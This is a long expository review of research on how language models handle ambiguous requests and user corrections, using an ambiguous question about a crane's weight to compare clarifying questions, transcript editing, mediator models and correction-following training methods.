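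The models gave firm answers in 78 percent of cases on average across five languages. They tended to either pick one referent or cover all of them, and seldom asked which one the user meant. GPT-4o did best in English, with 81 percent of its replies acceptable, while GPT-4o mini stayed below 13 percent in every language. When the user also asked for simple language, the share of firm answers rose to 97 percent and the stronger models' scores dropped sharply.

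Ellinger and Groh treat answering for every possible referent as a weakness because long replies take effort to read. Under the cost rule, answering for both is often the best choice when there are two possibilities and each answer is short. Assuming the user means the helicopter, without saying so, is the more serious problem.

They then trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies to make a model more likely to write the better one. All 1,388 pairs were about things that can fly. On other questions, such as why something is sweet or loud, the share of acceptable replies rose from 13.5 to 96.5 percent.

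That is a large improvement, but the scoring makes it easy to achieve. A clarifying question always counted as correct, so a model that always asked would score 100 percent on the main comparison. The trained model asked 60 percent of the time. That comparison used only ambiguous questions, so it can't show whether the trained model would also ask when only one referent makes sense.

### Simple definitions leave out senses

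In *Simplifications are Absolutists* (2025), Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh asked five models to define 164 nouns with more than one meaning, such as "bat". They asked for a definition, a definition in simple language, or an explanation "like I am 5 years old".

A reply counted as complete if it gave every main meaning listed in WordNet, or if it asked for context or mentioned that the word had other meanings. GPT-4o mini did the scoring. It agreed with a human on 93 percent of replies about whether they gave one meaning or several, and on 86 percent about whether they asked for context or mentioned other meanings. The results, in percent of replies, were:

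| Model | Several meanings: normal | Several meanings: simple | Several meanings: age 5 | Complete: normal | Complete: simple | Complete: age 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 90.2 | 82.4 | 33.3 | 83.7 | 44.4 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94.1 | 71.9 | 9.8 | 79.7 | 37.3 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.4 | 70.6 | 11.1 | 79.1 | 31.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.4 | 61.4 | 8.5 | 78.4 | 22.2 | 1.3 |
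| DeepSeek-V3 | 92.2 | 61.4 | 10.5 | 68.6 | 25.5 | 2.0 |

The incomplete replies favoured the more common meanings, so asking for simple language made the bias towards dominant senses more visible. Completeness is a strict standard, though, and a five-year-old who asks about bats may be better off with one clear explanation and a brief note that "bat" can also mean something used in sport.

Adding a sentence to the prompt to remind the model that some words have more than one meaning helped considerably. Llama 4 Maverick's share of complete replies rose by 39 points when the prompt asked for simple language and by 51 points when it asked for an explanation for a five-year-old. But GPT-4o mini did 17 points worse on normal definitions. It covered slightly more meanings than before, so it probably did worse because it mentioned less often that a word had other meanings.

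Ellinger and colleagues also trained Llama 3.1 8B on 116 preference pairs, all from simple-language requests. On 98 words it hadn't seen in training, the share of complete replies rose 11 points to 91 percent for normal definitions, 26 points to 76 percent for simple ones, and 14 points to 19 percent for definitions aimed at five-year-olds.

With simple language, most of the gain came from replies that asked for context or mentioned that other meanings existed. Their share rose by 37 points, while the share that listed every meaning rose by only 2. The gain is still useful, because a user who knows that another sense exists can ask for it. But the researchers didn't test words with a single meaning, where the trained model might add pointless warnings. The model also often replied in English to questions in other languages.

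Ellinger and Groh also used similar definitions to test the model they had trained on flying things. In French, the share of replies to normal requests that showed awareness of other senses rose from 15 to 98 percent. In English, the share was already 97 percent without the training, and with simple language the trained model did slightly worse than the untrained one (61 percent against 64). Training on unclear references can therefore carry over to word senses, but these results suggest it would hardly help a crane user writing in English.

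### Training a model to list its readings

A model can answer each reading of an ambiguous request instead of only mentioning that other readings exist. In *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, Saparina and Lapata (2025) trained Qwen3 4B to write a numbered list of up to five interpretations, each followed by its answer. One request was to show "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget". The budget might apply to both kinds of film or only to thrillers, so the model writes a separate database query for each reading.

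They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many replies and learns from a numerical reward. The reward depends on whether the request is ambiguous:

ambiguous request: reward = correct answers found / correct answers that exist

clear request: reward = correct answers found / answers given

When an answer can be partly right, each match earns partial credit. In the crane example, "How much does a crane weigh?" has two correct answers, so giving only the machine's weight earns 1/2 and giving both earns 1. "How much does a crane, the bird, weigh?" has only one, so adding the machine's weight lowers the reward from 1 to 1/2. Saparina and Lapata needed only the correct answers for training, not written interpretations or clarifying questions.

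The share of ambiguous database requests for which the model found every correct query rose from 3.8 to 74.1 percent. On a different set of database questions, without further training, the share rose from 9.3 to 49.1 percent. For ambiguous questions about a passage in a conversation, it rose from 45.5 to 61.0 percent. Human judges found that about nine in ten interpretations fitted the answers that followed them.

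The drawback is extra answers that nobody needs. On clear questions about a passage, only 40.7 percent of the model's answers matched the correct one, almost the same as before training. Saparina and Lapata had deliberately shown the model three ambiguous examples for every clear one, although clear questions outnumbered ambiguous ones almost eight to one in the original data. They argue that when safety is at stake, extra readings are better than a wrong guess made without telling the user. For an ordinary question about cranes, a list of four readings would waste most users' time.

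The model sometimes ignored earlier messages when it listed interpretations. If it did that after the user said "I mean the bird", it could still list the machine as one of two possible readings, even though they had just ruled it out.

### Corrections still have to work

These methods can prevent a wrong first reading, but none of the tests shows that a model updates well after making one. In ClarifyMT-Bench, the simulated user replies to a clarifying question and never has to reject a wrong answer. Berant and colleagues end each conversation once the assistant has answered. The studies of references, definitions and interpretations score only a single reply.

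Suppose 1,000 people ask about cranes, and an assistant that always guesses picks the wrong sense for 200 of them. If a tenth of the corrections fail, 20 users get a bad second answer. If the assistant instead asks three quarters of the users which sense they mean and guesses for the rest, it makes about 50 wrong guesses, and about 5 corrections fail. Fewer users get a bad second answer, but the assistant is no better at handling corrections, because a tenth of them still fail.

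The remaining corrections might be even harder. An assistant that asks only when unsure will keep guessing when one sense seems overwhelmingly likely, and those are the words for which frequency biases it most strongly towards the wrong answer.

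## Changing the conversation history after a correction

When an assistant answers about the wrong kind of crane, an ordinary correction leaves that answer in the transcript and adds a message below it. The user, or software acting for them, can also change the conversation history that the model reads before its next answer. This can remove text that later answers might anchor on, but it can also remove information the user still needs.

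### What a user can remove

Suppose the crane user began with "I'm writing a quiz for eight-year-olds, so keep your answers short", then asked how much a crane weighs and got the tonnages. They can continue in four ways. (The table leaves out the assistant's brief reply to the message about the quiz.)

| What the user does | What the model reads before its next answer |
|---|---|
| Sends a short correction | Quiz message, original question, answer about machines, "I mean the bird" |
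| Restates the whole question | Quiz message, original question, answer about machines, "How much does a crane, the bird, weigh?" |
| Edits the original question | Quiz message, "How much does a crane, the bird, weigh?" |
| Starts a new conversation | "How much does a crane, the bird, weigh?" |

Restating the question leaves the earlier messages in the history, but the last message then makes sense without them. This should also help a search assistant that has to turn that message into a query. In Laban and colleagues' experiments, which split tasks across several messages, restating everything at the end helped only partly.

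Editing the question removes the answer about machines but keeps the message about the quiz, while starting a new conversation removes both. A new conversation helps only if the user names the sense this time, because "How much does a crane weigh?" will probably get the machine's weight again. Nobody seems to have compared these four options for ambiguous words, but after an edit the model sees almost the same text as in a single-turn control, so an assistant that passes the control should also do well after an edit.

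*Mutable Transcripts* (Barry and Hines, 2026) reports that Gemini allows edits only to the latest message, while ChatGPT and Claude allow edits to any message and start a separate branch from there. But a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Cannot Edit Old Messages Or Reroll Responses* complains that ChatGPT locks each message as soon as they send the next one, so the rules may depend on the version or app. Editing the question before sending any correction, while it is still the latest message, is therefore safest.

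ChatGPT's "Branch in a new chat" won't necessarily help. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has added a great new feature* explains that it copies the entire conversation up to the chosen message, so a branch that starts from the answer about machines includes that answer. Users may not be able to delete only the bad answer either. When Bharat_Chourasiya suggested finer controls for ChatGPT in *Delete individual messages*, a forum reply said ChatGPT had no standard way to remove one message and recommended copying the useful parts into a new chat.

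Most people just send another message. Barry and Hines asked 17 people, nearly all of them technology professionals, how they usually correct a chatbot. Sixteen send a follow-up, 12 copy and modify their earlier prompt, six edit the earlier message and four start again. (They could choose more than one answer.)

### Telling the model to start again

A user can also leave the old answer in place and tell the model to disregard it, which Lin and colleagues call rollback. After the clarification, they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. The crane user might write, "I mean the bird. Forget what you assumed about my question and answer it from scratch."

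The method is meant to replace patching, in which a model edits its old answer, with rebuilding:

patching: new answer = Patch(old answer, correction)

rebuilding: new answer = Generate(remaining readings, conversation, correction)

The remaining readings are those the correction doesn't contradict, plus any new ones it introduces. "I mean the bird" leaves only the bird. "I mean the yoga pose" rules out the bird and the machine and adds a third reading. In both formulas the model still has access to the old answer, so a prompt like this works only if the model follows it.

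Rollback raised the success rate from 17.5 to 27.5 percent and reduced the average residue score from 0.100 to zero. These percentages would fit groups of about 40 conversations, with 11 successes instead of 7. Chance could easily produce that difference. An average of 0.100 over 40 answers is only 4 points of residue in total, so the fall to zero may involve just a few answers. Lin and colleagues didn't test whether repeating the correction would have helped as much. They present the result as a check on their explanation rather than a general solution, which seems right, since nearly three quarters of the tasks failed even with rollback.

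In another small test, they compared four policies for handling an ambiguous request:

| Policy | What the model does | Committed to a wrong reading (%) | Average residue score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Answers immediately | 40.0 | 1.20 |
| List assumptions | States its assumptions, then answers anyway | 27.3 | 0.82 |
| Ask first | Asks a clarifying question before answering | 0.0 | 0.40 |
| Two-phase | Settles what is unclear, then writes an answer based only on the clarified request | 0.0 | 0.00 |

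Each group may have had only about ten conversations, so the first two rows could differ by a single wrong commitment. The interventions together made up 200 of the study's more than 7,000 trials. The residue under "ask first" is surprising, because the model hadn't yet committed to a wrong reading. Lin and colleagues suggest that asking delays the commitment but doesn't ensure that the model rebuilds its answer afterwards. With so few conversations, a few odd scores could also explain the residue.

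The two-phase policy has to be in place before the first answer, because once the crane user has received the tonnages, only rollback is still possible.

### Rewriting the conversation around the user's request

A more reliable way to make a model disregard an old answer is to leave it out of the text the model reads. Software can do this automatically after each message. Liu and colleagues place a second model, which they call a mediator, between the user and the assistant:

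1. The mediator receives the transcript and a short list of rules.
2. It rewrites everything the user wants as one complete request.
3. The assistant receives only that request and answers it.

For the crane conversation, a good rewrite would be "I'm writing a quiz for eight-year-olds. In a short answer, how much does a crane, the bird, weigh?" This keeps the correction and the length instruction but drops the tonnages.

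Another model derives the rules by comparing failed conversations with successful single-message versions of the same tasks, using five examples of each kind of task. One rule is to take details only from the user and ignore the assistant's answers. Another is to remove conversational words such as "actually". As with search queries, removing them is harmless only if the correction that follows is kept.

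Liu and colleagues tested the mediator on four kinds of split task, running each task five times. These are the average scores, in percent:

| Assistant | Whole request in one message | Split conversation | Split conversation with mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.9 | 53.6 | 73.9 |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.1 | 48.5 | 72.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 94.7 | 60.8 | 81.9 |

The mediator recovered about three fifths of the loss for each model. For GPT-4o-mini, replacing the transcript with an ordinary summary raised the score only to 54.7, and a system that stores and retrieves facts about the user raised it to 56.5. However, the test suits the mediator well because the mediator's rules come from the benchmark's own single-message requests. The simulated users also all reveal information in much the same way, so real users may be harder to summarise.

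The mediator also reads the assistant's old answers while working out what the user wants, so it could pick up the same wrong assumption. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) proposes a method called AC3 that prevents this:

1. A separate model, the analyser, reads only the user's messages and the system's instructions, and writes down what the user wants.
2. It compares this description with the full conversation and lists what the assistant got right and wrong.
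3. Its findings then change what the assistant reads next. "Augment" adds the analysis to the transcript. "Reset" replaces the transcript with the description, any earlier work the analyser approved and the user's latest message. "Rewrite" has a model restructure the whole conversation.

After the user says "I mean the bird", Reset should leave the assistant with a request for a bird's weight, suitable for a children's quiz, and no mention of counterweights.

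Augment worked better when the analyser couldn't see the assistant's answers in the first step. With this restriction, the assistant solved 80 percent of the mathematics tasks, 53 percent of the code tasks and 32 percent of the database tasks. Without it, the scores fell to 40, 11 and 8 percent, and telling the analyser to rely only on the user's requirements didn't close the gap. With no analysis, the scores were 60, 16 and 4 percent. Each score comes from one run on about 20 difficult conversations, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the drops are large.

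The mediator succeeds even though it reads everything, perhaps because it has no second step that could treat a first step's mistaken description as fact. A single-step analyser that also read everything scored 55 percent in mathematics and 21 percent in code, better than the two-step version that saw the old answers.

Most of AC3's results come from conversations chosen because the assistant had failed in them, which makes large gains easier. The fairest results come from complete sets of tasks. On 107 database tasks, GPT-5.4-mini scored 56.1 percent with the full transcript, 69.2 percent without any of the assistant's earlier answers, and 75.7 percent with Reset. On 100 code tasks, Reset raised the score from 83.0 to 92.0 percent.

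A shorter transcript alone doesn't explain these gains. The score fell to between 47.7 and 53.3 percent when a model was told to summarise each database conversation faithfully. The model flagged no errors in 340 summaries when its instructions didn't ask it to look for them. A faithful summary of the crane conversation would include the tonnages.

In mathematics, part of the gain came from the analyser solving the problem itself. In one set of tests, its notes contained the answer in 47 percent of cases, and the other cases showed no clear gain. On real conversations, GPT-5-mini, used as a judge, chose AC3's replies over the alternatives in 72 to 92 percent of comparisons, depending on the version. But in one check, three other judges rated replies written without any of the assistant's earlier answers higher than those written after a Reset.

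Reading only the user's messages also leaves the intended sense unclear if the assistant has asked, "Do you mean the bird or the machine?" and the user has replied, "The first one." The analyser might still identify the bird in the second step, which includes the question, but the study didn't measure how well it handles such replies.

### Editing the history on request

Barry and Hines give the user control over the rewriting. Their prototype adds an "Edit History" mode to an ordinary chat window. The user types an instruction, such as "I meant the bird, not the machine". The software sends this with the full transcript to Gemini 2.5, which rewrites the messages on both sides, and the new transcript replaces the old one:

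new transcript = f(old transcript, edit instruction)

The crane conversation would then read as if the user had asked about the bird from the start.

The 17 participants tried three tasks with both the prototype and ordinary chat. In one, they asked for Ireland's GDP in 2021, then wrote "Sorry, I meant Iceland, not Ireland", and later changed the year to 2022. This is close to the crane user's correction, except that it fixes the user's own slip rather than the assistant's misreading of an ambiguous word. Participants found corrections easier to make with the prototype and were more confident that the chatbot would follow them. Fifteen of the 17 said they would be likely to use the feature.

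In a sample conversation from the GDP task, the ordinary transcript had 422 tokens, 56 percent of them in messages that a later correction had superseded. The edited transcript had 169 tokens, none of them superseded. The feature is meant to produce this difference, so the difference isn't evidence of better answers. The study didn't measure whether later replies were more accurate, and participants' confidence can't show whether they were.

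The prototype's prompt requires the model to keep all formatting, including leaving lists as lists unless the user asks otherwise. This could even preserve residue from the answer about machines. For example, the rewritten answer might sort birds into light, medium and heavy duty. The user would have trouble seeing where this odd structure came from, because the transcript would no longer show the original answer.

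Some participants worried about losing useful information from the original conversation or wanted to compare it with the changed version. Barry and Hines suggest previews, an undo function and a record of earlier versions. They also warn that changing old messages makes it less clear why the assistant behaves as it does, and that legal or audited work may require a fixed record.

*Deep Interaction* (2026) describes a more precise form of editing, in which the user edits the assistant's answer directly, as in a document with tracked changes. The software sorts the text into deleted, inserted and retained parts, then uses them with the original question to produce a corrected answer. This method suits an answer that is mostly right, but the answer about tower cranes has nothing worth retaining, and any heading the user forgets to delete would become part of the next draft.

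### Finding the inference that went wrong

If a user writes only "No, that's not it" after a long exchange, the assistant first has to work out which of its earlier inferences was wrong. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, 2026) proposes a method for this called Loci. It needs a list of everything the user might want and a record of which possibilities each inference ruled out.

Suppose an assistant is trying to guess which crane a user means. Its list contains a tower crane, a mobile crane and two birds, the common crane and the whooping crane. The assistant has inferred from one remark that the crane is a machine, and from another that the crane travels. Only the mobile crane fits both, so the assistant guesses that, and the user says it is wrong.

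Loci considers each remaining possibility and asks which inferences would have to be wrong if it were the right one. In the simplest version, all possibilities start out equally likely and each inference has the same assumed chance of being right, say 90 percent. A possibility is multiplied by 0.9 for each inference that allows it and by 0.1 for each one that excludes it:

| Possibility | "It is a machine" | "It travels" | Weight | Probability |
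|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower crane | Allows | Excludes | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 | 1/3 |
| Common crane | Excludes | Allows | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1/3 |
| Whooping crane | Excludes | Allows | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 1/3 |

The probability that an inference excluded the right answer is the sum of the probabilities of everything it excludes:

cᵢ = sum of b(x) over every possibility x that inference i excludes

Here b(x) is the probability in the last column. The score is 2/3 for "It is a machine" and 1/3 for "It travels".

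The assistant compares each inference's score with two thresholds, given invented values of 0.4 and 0.9 here. It keeps an inference that scores below 0.4, asks the user about one that scores from 0.4 up to 0.9, and removes without asking any that scores 0.9 or more. It starts with the highest score and asks, "Is it a machine?" The user says no, so the assistant drops that inference. It keeps "It travels" and has two birds left to choose between.

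The list affects the result. If it contained ten species of bird instead of two, the score for "It is a machine" would be 10/11, or 0.91, and the assistant would remove that inference without asking. Better starting probabilities could prevent this, for example by dividing the bird's share among the species.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on failed games of Twenty Questions, with Llama 3.1 8B playing both the assistant and the user. The games covered animals, food, objects and places, with 21 to 37 possible answers in each category. They measured recovery by counting every further question, check and wrong guess before the correct guess. Loci reduced this count by 46 to 79 percent compared with the best alternative in each category.

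Part of this saving came from Loci removing inferences without checking them, whereas the best alternatives always checked. When Loci also had to check everything, it saved 35 to 50 percent. Starting again took an average of 41.8 further steps, compared with 8.1 for Loci. The researchers also asked Llama to find its own mistakes. When every inference was checked, this took an average of 21.2 further steps, compared with 12.5 for Loci. Like the AC3 results, this suggests that a model may struggle to work out what went wrong in a conversation it has misunderstood.

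The main limitation is that the list must be finite and contain the right answer. A dictionary could supply one for the senses of "crane", but no list covers every person or company called Crane. Loci also assumes that the user's goal never changes. If someone switches from machines to birds halfway through, it would treat an inference that had been correct as the mistake. A correction like "I mean the bird" already largely identifies the mistake, so the method is most useful when the user's objection is vague.

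### What removal loses

After learning the bird's weight, the crane user might ask, "How many of those would equal the first one you described?" If they edited the original question, the assistant can no longer see what it described first. The AC3 study shows how much this kind of dependence matters. These are GPT-5.4's scores, in percent:

| Test | Where the needed information is | Full transcript | No assistant answers | Reset |
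|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split tasks | All in the user's messages | 60.4 | 74.5 | 77.2 |
| Joint work on mathematics and code | Partly in earlier drafts | 55.0 | 60.0 | 62.5 |
| Telephone troubleshooting | Test results only in the assistant's messages | 68.4 | 0.0 | 57.9 |

In the second row, the differences are at most three problems out of 40. In the third row, the assistant without its old messages kept repeating tests until it ran out of steps. That row uses a more cautious version of Reset, which still scored lower than the full transcript.

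Reset failed to separate good text from bad. It removed a planted false statement in 97.6 percent of test conversations, but it also removed 61 of 66 natural passages, including all those that had been helping the assistant. The improvement on split tasks therefore seems to come from restating the user's request clearly rather than from selecting which text to keep.

Valid details from the user can also disappear. A new conversation loses the instruction to write for eight-year-olds, and editing an early message hides everything after it. In *Conversation rewound after editing a prompt* on OpenAI's forum, wthrhonda211 reported that more than 300 messages had vanished from a ChatGPT conversation. Someone replied that the messages were probably on another branch, which the user could reopen. The mediator and AC3 should keep such details, but only if the rewriting model includes them.

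Loci can lose valid details when one inference contains several. In tests based on hotel and restaurant searches, the assistant might record "cheap, in the west" when the user had asked for somewhere cheap in the east. Removing that entry discards the correct detail, "cheap", along with the wrong location. Always removing the suspected entry still took the fewest further steps in these tests, an average of 2.1, compared with 2.6 when the assistant chose between keeping, checking and removing. One question was enough to recover a lost detail. But when the task was to identify one of 200 bird species, always removing took 217 steps on average, compared with 20.5 for the policy with thresholds.

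The crane user's situation is closer to the hotel case. They can repeat the quiz instruction in one sentence, so they lose little by starting a new conversation. If they have already written half the quiz with the assistant, they would do better to edit the question while it is still the latest message, or to restate it in full and keep the rest of the conversation.

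## Training models to follow corrections

Training can change how a model responds to a conversation history that still contains the wrong answer, whereas editing the history changes what the model reads. Saparina and Lapata trained a model to cover several interpretations before the user had chosen one. Other methods from 2026 train models to give the right answer once the user's messages have made the request clear.

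These methods use the gap that Laban and colleagues measured between tasks stated in one message and the same tasks spread over a conversation. In *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026; not the Lin and colleagues who measured residue) gave Qwen3-8B school mathematics problems both ways. The model solved 90.2 percent of the problems when each came in one message, and 65.9 percent when the details arrived one at a time. Since the model can usually solve the single-message version, its behaviour on that version can serve as the teacher. For the crane user, the single-message version is "How much does a crane, the bird, weigh?" Training should make the model's answer after "I mean the bird" resemble its answer to that question.

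### Rewarding answers that fit the clean request

Chen and colleagues, who diagnosed contextual inertia, used reinforcement learning. They first selected conversations in which the model was right more often with the clean request than with the conversation. For example, a conversation qualifies if the model gives the bird's weight in nine of ten attempts at the clean request but in only six of ten after the correction. Conversations with equal scores don't qualify, because at nine of ten there is nothing to fix, and at two of ten the model has few correct answers to learn from.

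For each selected conversation, the model writes eight final answers, and each earns a reward:

R = Rᵥ + αRₛ

Rᵥ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. Rₛ, the single-turn anchor reward, measures how likely the model would have been, before this training, to write the same answer to the clean request:

Rₛ = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability of the answer's first token, p₂ that of the second, and so on. Taking the nth root stops long answers from scoring lower just because they are long. A three-token answer with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 0.6. (This "anchor" is a fixed reference point, meant to counteract anchoring on the old answer.)

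The weight α is one divided by the number of answers, so 1/8. With invented values of Rₛ, three of the eight answers in the crane conversation might score as follows:

| Answer after "I mean the bird" | Rᵥ | Rₛ | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bird's weight | 1 | 0.6 | 1.075 |
| The bird's weight, then a comparison with a tower crane | 1 | 0.4 | 1.050 |
| The weight of a tower crane | 0 | 0.2 | 0.025 |

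Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. Checking only the weight can't distinguish the first two answers, but the anchor reward slightly favours the one without residue. Because α is small, a correct answer never scores below the group's average if at least one of the eight is wrong. If all eight are correct, only the anchor reward separates them, so answers with residue should become less likely.

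Chen and colleagues trained four small models on a few hundred conversations each. In one of their tests, the user first states a whole problem with some wrong values and then corrects them one message at a time. The table shows the percentage of these problems that each model solved.

| Model | Before training | Reward for correct answers only | Both rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.3 | 73.4 | 74.5 |
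| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 83.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.4 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5 | 62.0 | 64.0 |

Training helped models follow corrections, but most of the gain came from the ordinary reward for correct answers, which raised the average by 10 points. The anchor reward added less than one more point, compared with about 6 points when users only supplied missing details. This may be because only 100 to 200 of each model's training conversations contained corrections, while in 400 the user only added details.

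When Chen and colleagues trained the models to copy correct single-message answers at the end of these conversations, three of the four got worse at handling corrections.

They also tested patterns that the training had not included. In the one closest to the crane conversation, the user gives a wrong value and corrects it in the next message before moving on to another detail. Training with both rewards raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 61.5 to 86.3 percent, but Qwen2.5-7B's only from 54.2 to 60.0 percent.

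Many questions about words have no answer that a program can check, so it matters whether the method works without Rᵥ, the reward for correct answers. Training with the anchor reward alone worked about as well as training with both rewards. But this result still depended on checking, because Chen and colleagues had used a checker to select the conversations. Without that selection, accuracy was lower, but the anchor reward still did about as well as Rᵥ did on the same conversations.

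### Matching predictions token by token

A reward gives one number for a whole answer. Distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions, gives a signal at every token. In self-distillation both are versions of the same model. The student reads the conversation, and the teacher reads the clean request. Both then predict each token of the same answer, and training reduces the difference:

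loss = average over the answer's tokens of D(student's probabilities, teacher's probabilities)

D is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and is zero when they are identical. One training step on the crane conversation could go like this, with invented probabilities:

1. The student reads the question, its own answer about tonnages and "I mean the bird". It begins a new answer: "Most cranes weigh a few kilograms, depending on the".
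2. For the next word, the student gives "species" a probability of 60 percent and "model" 40 percent.
3. The teacher reads "How much does a crane, the bird, weigh?" and the same unfinished answer. It gives "species" 99 percent and "model" 1 percent.
4. The difference is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.99) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.01), or about 1.18.
5. Training adjusts the student to reduce this difference. If the probability of "model" falls to 20 percent, the difference falls to about 0.43.

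The formula in step 4 is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the version of D that Lin and colleagues use. It heavily penalises the student for assigning high probability to a word that the teacher assigns low probability, so it can target a single word of residue.

Structural residue is probably harder to remove this way. If the student has already generated the heading "Light-duty cranes:", that heading is also in the teacher's input, so the teacher may assign a high probability to "Medium-duty cranes:" next. The signal is clearest at the first word of the unsuitable structure.

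Several teams have used self-distillation for conversations. Lin and colleagues call their version canonical-context on-policy distillation. *Found in Conversation* (Chen, Wu and Leskovec, 2026) adds a first stage that teaches the model to wait for missing details. *MAIGO* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also trains the replies before the last one. Intent-OPSD, from the team that built Intent-Eval (Chen and colleagues), takes account of whether the user accepted or rejected a change.

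| Method | What the teacher reads | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| *Found in Conversation* | All the user's details as a list in one message | 92–100% of the original single-message accuracy in mathematics, for models with 3 to 14 billion parameters |
| Canonical-context distillation | The original complete request | Qwen3-8B rose from 65.9% to 82.5% in mathematics |
| MAIGO | For earlier replies, the user's messages without the assistant's; for the last reply, the complete request as well | Qwen2.5-7B rose from 52.8% to 66.1% across four kinds of task |
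| Intent-OPSD | The complete request that matches the user's decision | Mean gain of 10.81 points across four models and four kinds of task |

These results aren't a ranking, because the models, tasks and simulated users differ.

### Learning to wait

The first stage of *Found in Conversation* trains a model to withhold its answer while a request is incomplete, and either say that it needs more information or ask for a specific detail. The second stage is self-distillation on the final answer. On Llama-3.1-8B, the first stage alone raised accuracy from 44.7 to 55.6 percent when the details of a request were split across messages. Both stages together raised it to 71.7 percent, about the same as the 71.5 percent the original model scored with all the details in one message.

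The smallest model, Llama-3.2-3B, also matched its original single-message score, but its accuracy on single messages fell from 60.2 to 52.6 percent. The four larger models lost at most 4.4 points on single messages.

Just telling a model to wait was unreliable. Three of the five models did worse when instructed not to answer until the user had stated every necessary value.

Learning to wait for missing information may not help the crane user much. Someone who knows what a snowball problem needs will notice that the melting rate is missing, but "How much does a crane weigh?" looks like a complete question. A model that doesn't notice the ambiguity will answer about the machine, and the user will then get the right answer only if the model handles the correction well.

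Chen, Wu and Leskovec tested corrections on only 20 problems, with ten conversations each. Whenever a message included a value, the simulated user gave a false one and corrected it later. The trained Llama-3.1-8B solved 69.5 percent of these tasks, against 71.0 percent when the user made no mistakes. This is encouraging, but the paper doesn't report how the untrained model handled the same corrections, so it's unclear whether training caused this resilience.

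### Learning to resist an old answer

Canonical-context distillation more directly targets the influence of an earlier answer. Lin and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B a complete mathematics problem, added an assistant message that gave a wrong numerical answer, and had the user ask for the final answer. Before distillation, the model's accuracy fell from 90.2 to 33.0 percent. After distillation, its accuracy was 89.3 percent on the same problems with the same misleading messages.

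A model could also pass this test by ignoring everything it had said before, which would be a problem when users refer back to old answers. To check for this, Lin and colleagues had the assistant generate a random number during the conversation and add it to the solution at the end. The trained model was right 82.5 percent of the time, the same as without the extra step. It could still use its earlier messages when the task required them, at least in this simple case.

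They also compared training with editing the transcript. When they replaced the untrained model's earlier replies with neutral acknowledgements of the same length, its accuracy in split conversations rose from 65.9 to 80.6 percent. The trained model reached 82.5 percent on these problems with the transcript intact.

In the test with the wrong answer, the original problem was complete and correct and the misleading text came later, so a model could succeed by always trusting the first message. The crane user instead needs the model to use the later message to work out what the first one meant. In another version of the test, the user supplied the misleading number as a supposedly verified hint. The trained model correctly resisted that too, scoring 88.3 percent against the untrained model's 63.1 percent. Nobody has tested whether the same model would accept a valid correction such as "I mean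 the bird".

### Following the user's decision

Removing the assistant's old answers from what the teacher reads isn't always enough, because the user's own messages can contain outdated details. In the Intent-Eval task about onions, the user mentions four bags, suggests two and then decides between them. A teacher that reads every message could make the same mistake as the student.

Intent-OPSD avoids this by choosing the teacher's request according to the decision:

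- If the user accepts two bags, the teacher reads a request for the price of two bags.
- If the user rejects two bags, or never suggests them, the teacher reads the original request for four.

The student reads the whole conversation in either case. Training gives equal weight to uninterrupted conversations, neutral questions, accepted changes and rejected changes. It uses only tasks that the teacher can solve in both the original and revised versions.

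The comparison method, supervised fine-tuning, trains the student to reproduce the teacher's correct answers. These are the average accuracies, in percent, for four models and four kinds of task:

| Conversation | Before training | Fine-tuning | Intent-OPSD | Gain from Intent-OPSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uninterrupted | 46.10 | 55.57 | 59.42 | 13.32 |
| Neutral questions | 42.71 | 51.83 | 55.55 | 12.84 |
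| Accepted change | 40.96 | 43.03 | 50.93 | 9.97 |
| Rejected change | 31.46 | 39.13 | 38.57 | 7.11 |

Accuracy improves in every row, but least in conversations where the user proposed a change. Before training, accuracy was 5.14 points lower with an accepted change than without interruption, and afterwards it was 8.49 points lower. For rejected changes, the gap grew from 14.64 to 20.85 points. The mean gain of 10.81 points therefore seems to come mostly from handling split tasks better in general, rather than from following decisions better.

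Still, the 10-point gain on accepted changes is substantial, and those changes are the closest to the crane user's correction. Intent-OPSD's largest improvement over fine-tuning, 7.90 points, was also on accepted changes. Both methods used task answers or predictions that matched the user's decision, so this comparison can't show how much that matching contributed. A fairer test would compare Intent-OPSD with a version whose teacher always read all the user's messages.

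The kind of task mattered even more. Function calls improved by 21.46 points on average, while code improved by only 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that choosing the right value can be enough to fix a function call, while a program can still fail for other reasons. An answer about a bird's weight is more like a function call in this respect.

### Using the correction itself

Intent-Eval supplies a complete, correct request for every conversation, but real conversations don't include one. A second model could write it, as the mediator does when it rewrites a conversation. Its mistakes would then be trained into the student. For example, if the user has said they mean the bird but the rewrite only says "How much does a crane weigh?", the teacher will probably favour the machine's weight, and the student will learn to ignore the correction.

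*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) proposes using the user's follow-up message directly. The model first answers a question, then the same model scores that answer again with the follow-up in view. Each token gets a learning signal:

signal = ln P(token | question, follow-up) − ln P(token | question)

If the model gave "tonnes" a probability of 50 percent before the correction and 0.5 percent with "I mean the bird" in its context, the signal is ln(0.005/0.5), or about −4.6, so training would make "tonnes" less likely.

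This doesn't need a clean request, but it changes the model's first answer to "How much does a crane weigh?" rather than its answer after the correction. That could be useful in an app for birdwatchers, who mean the bird more often than writers in the general training data do.

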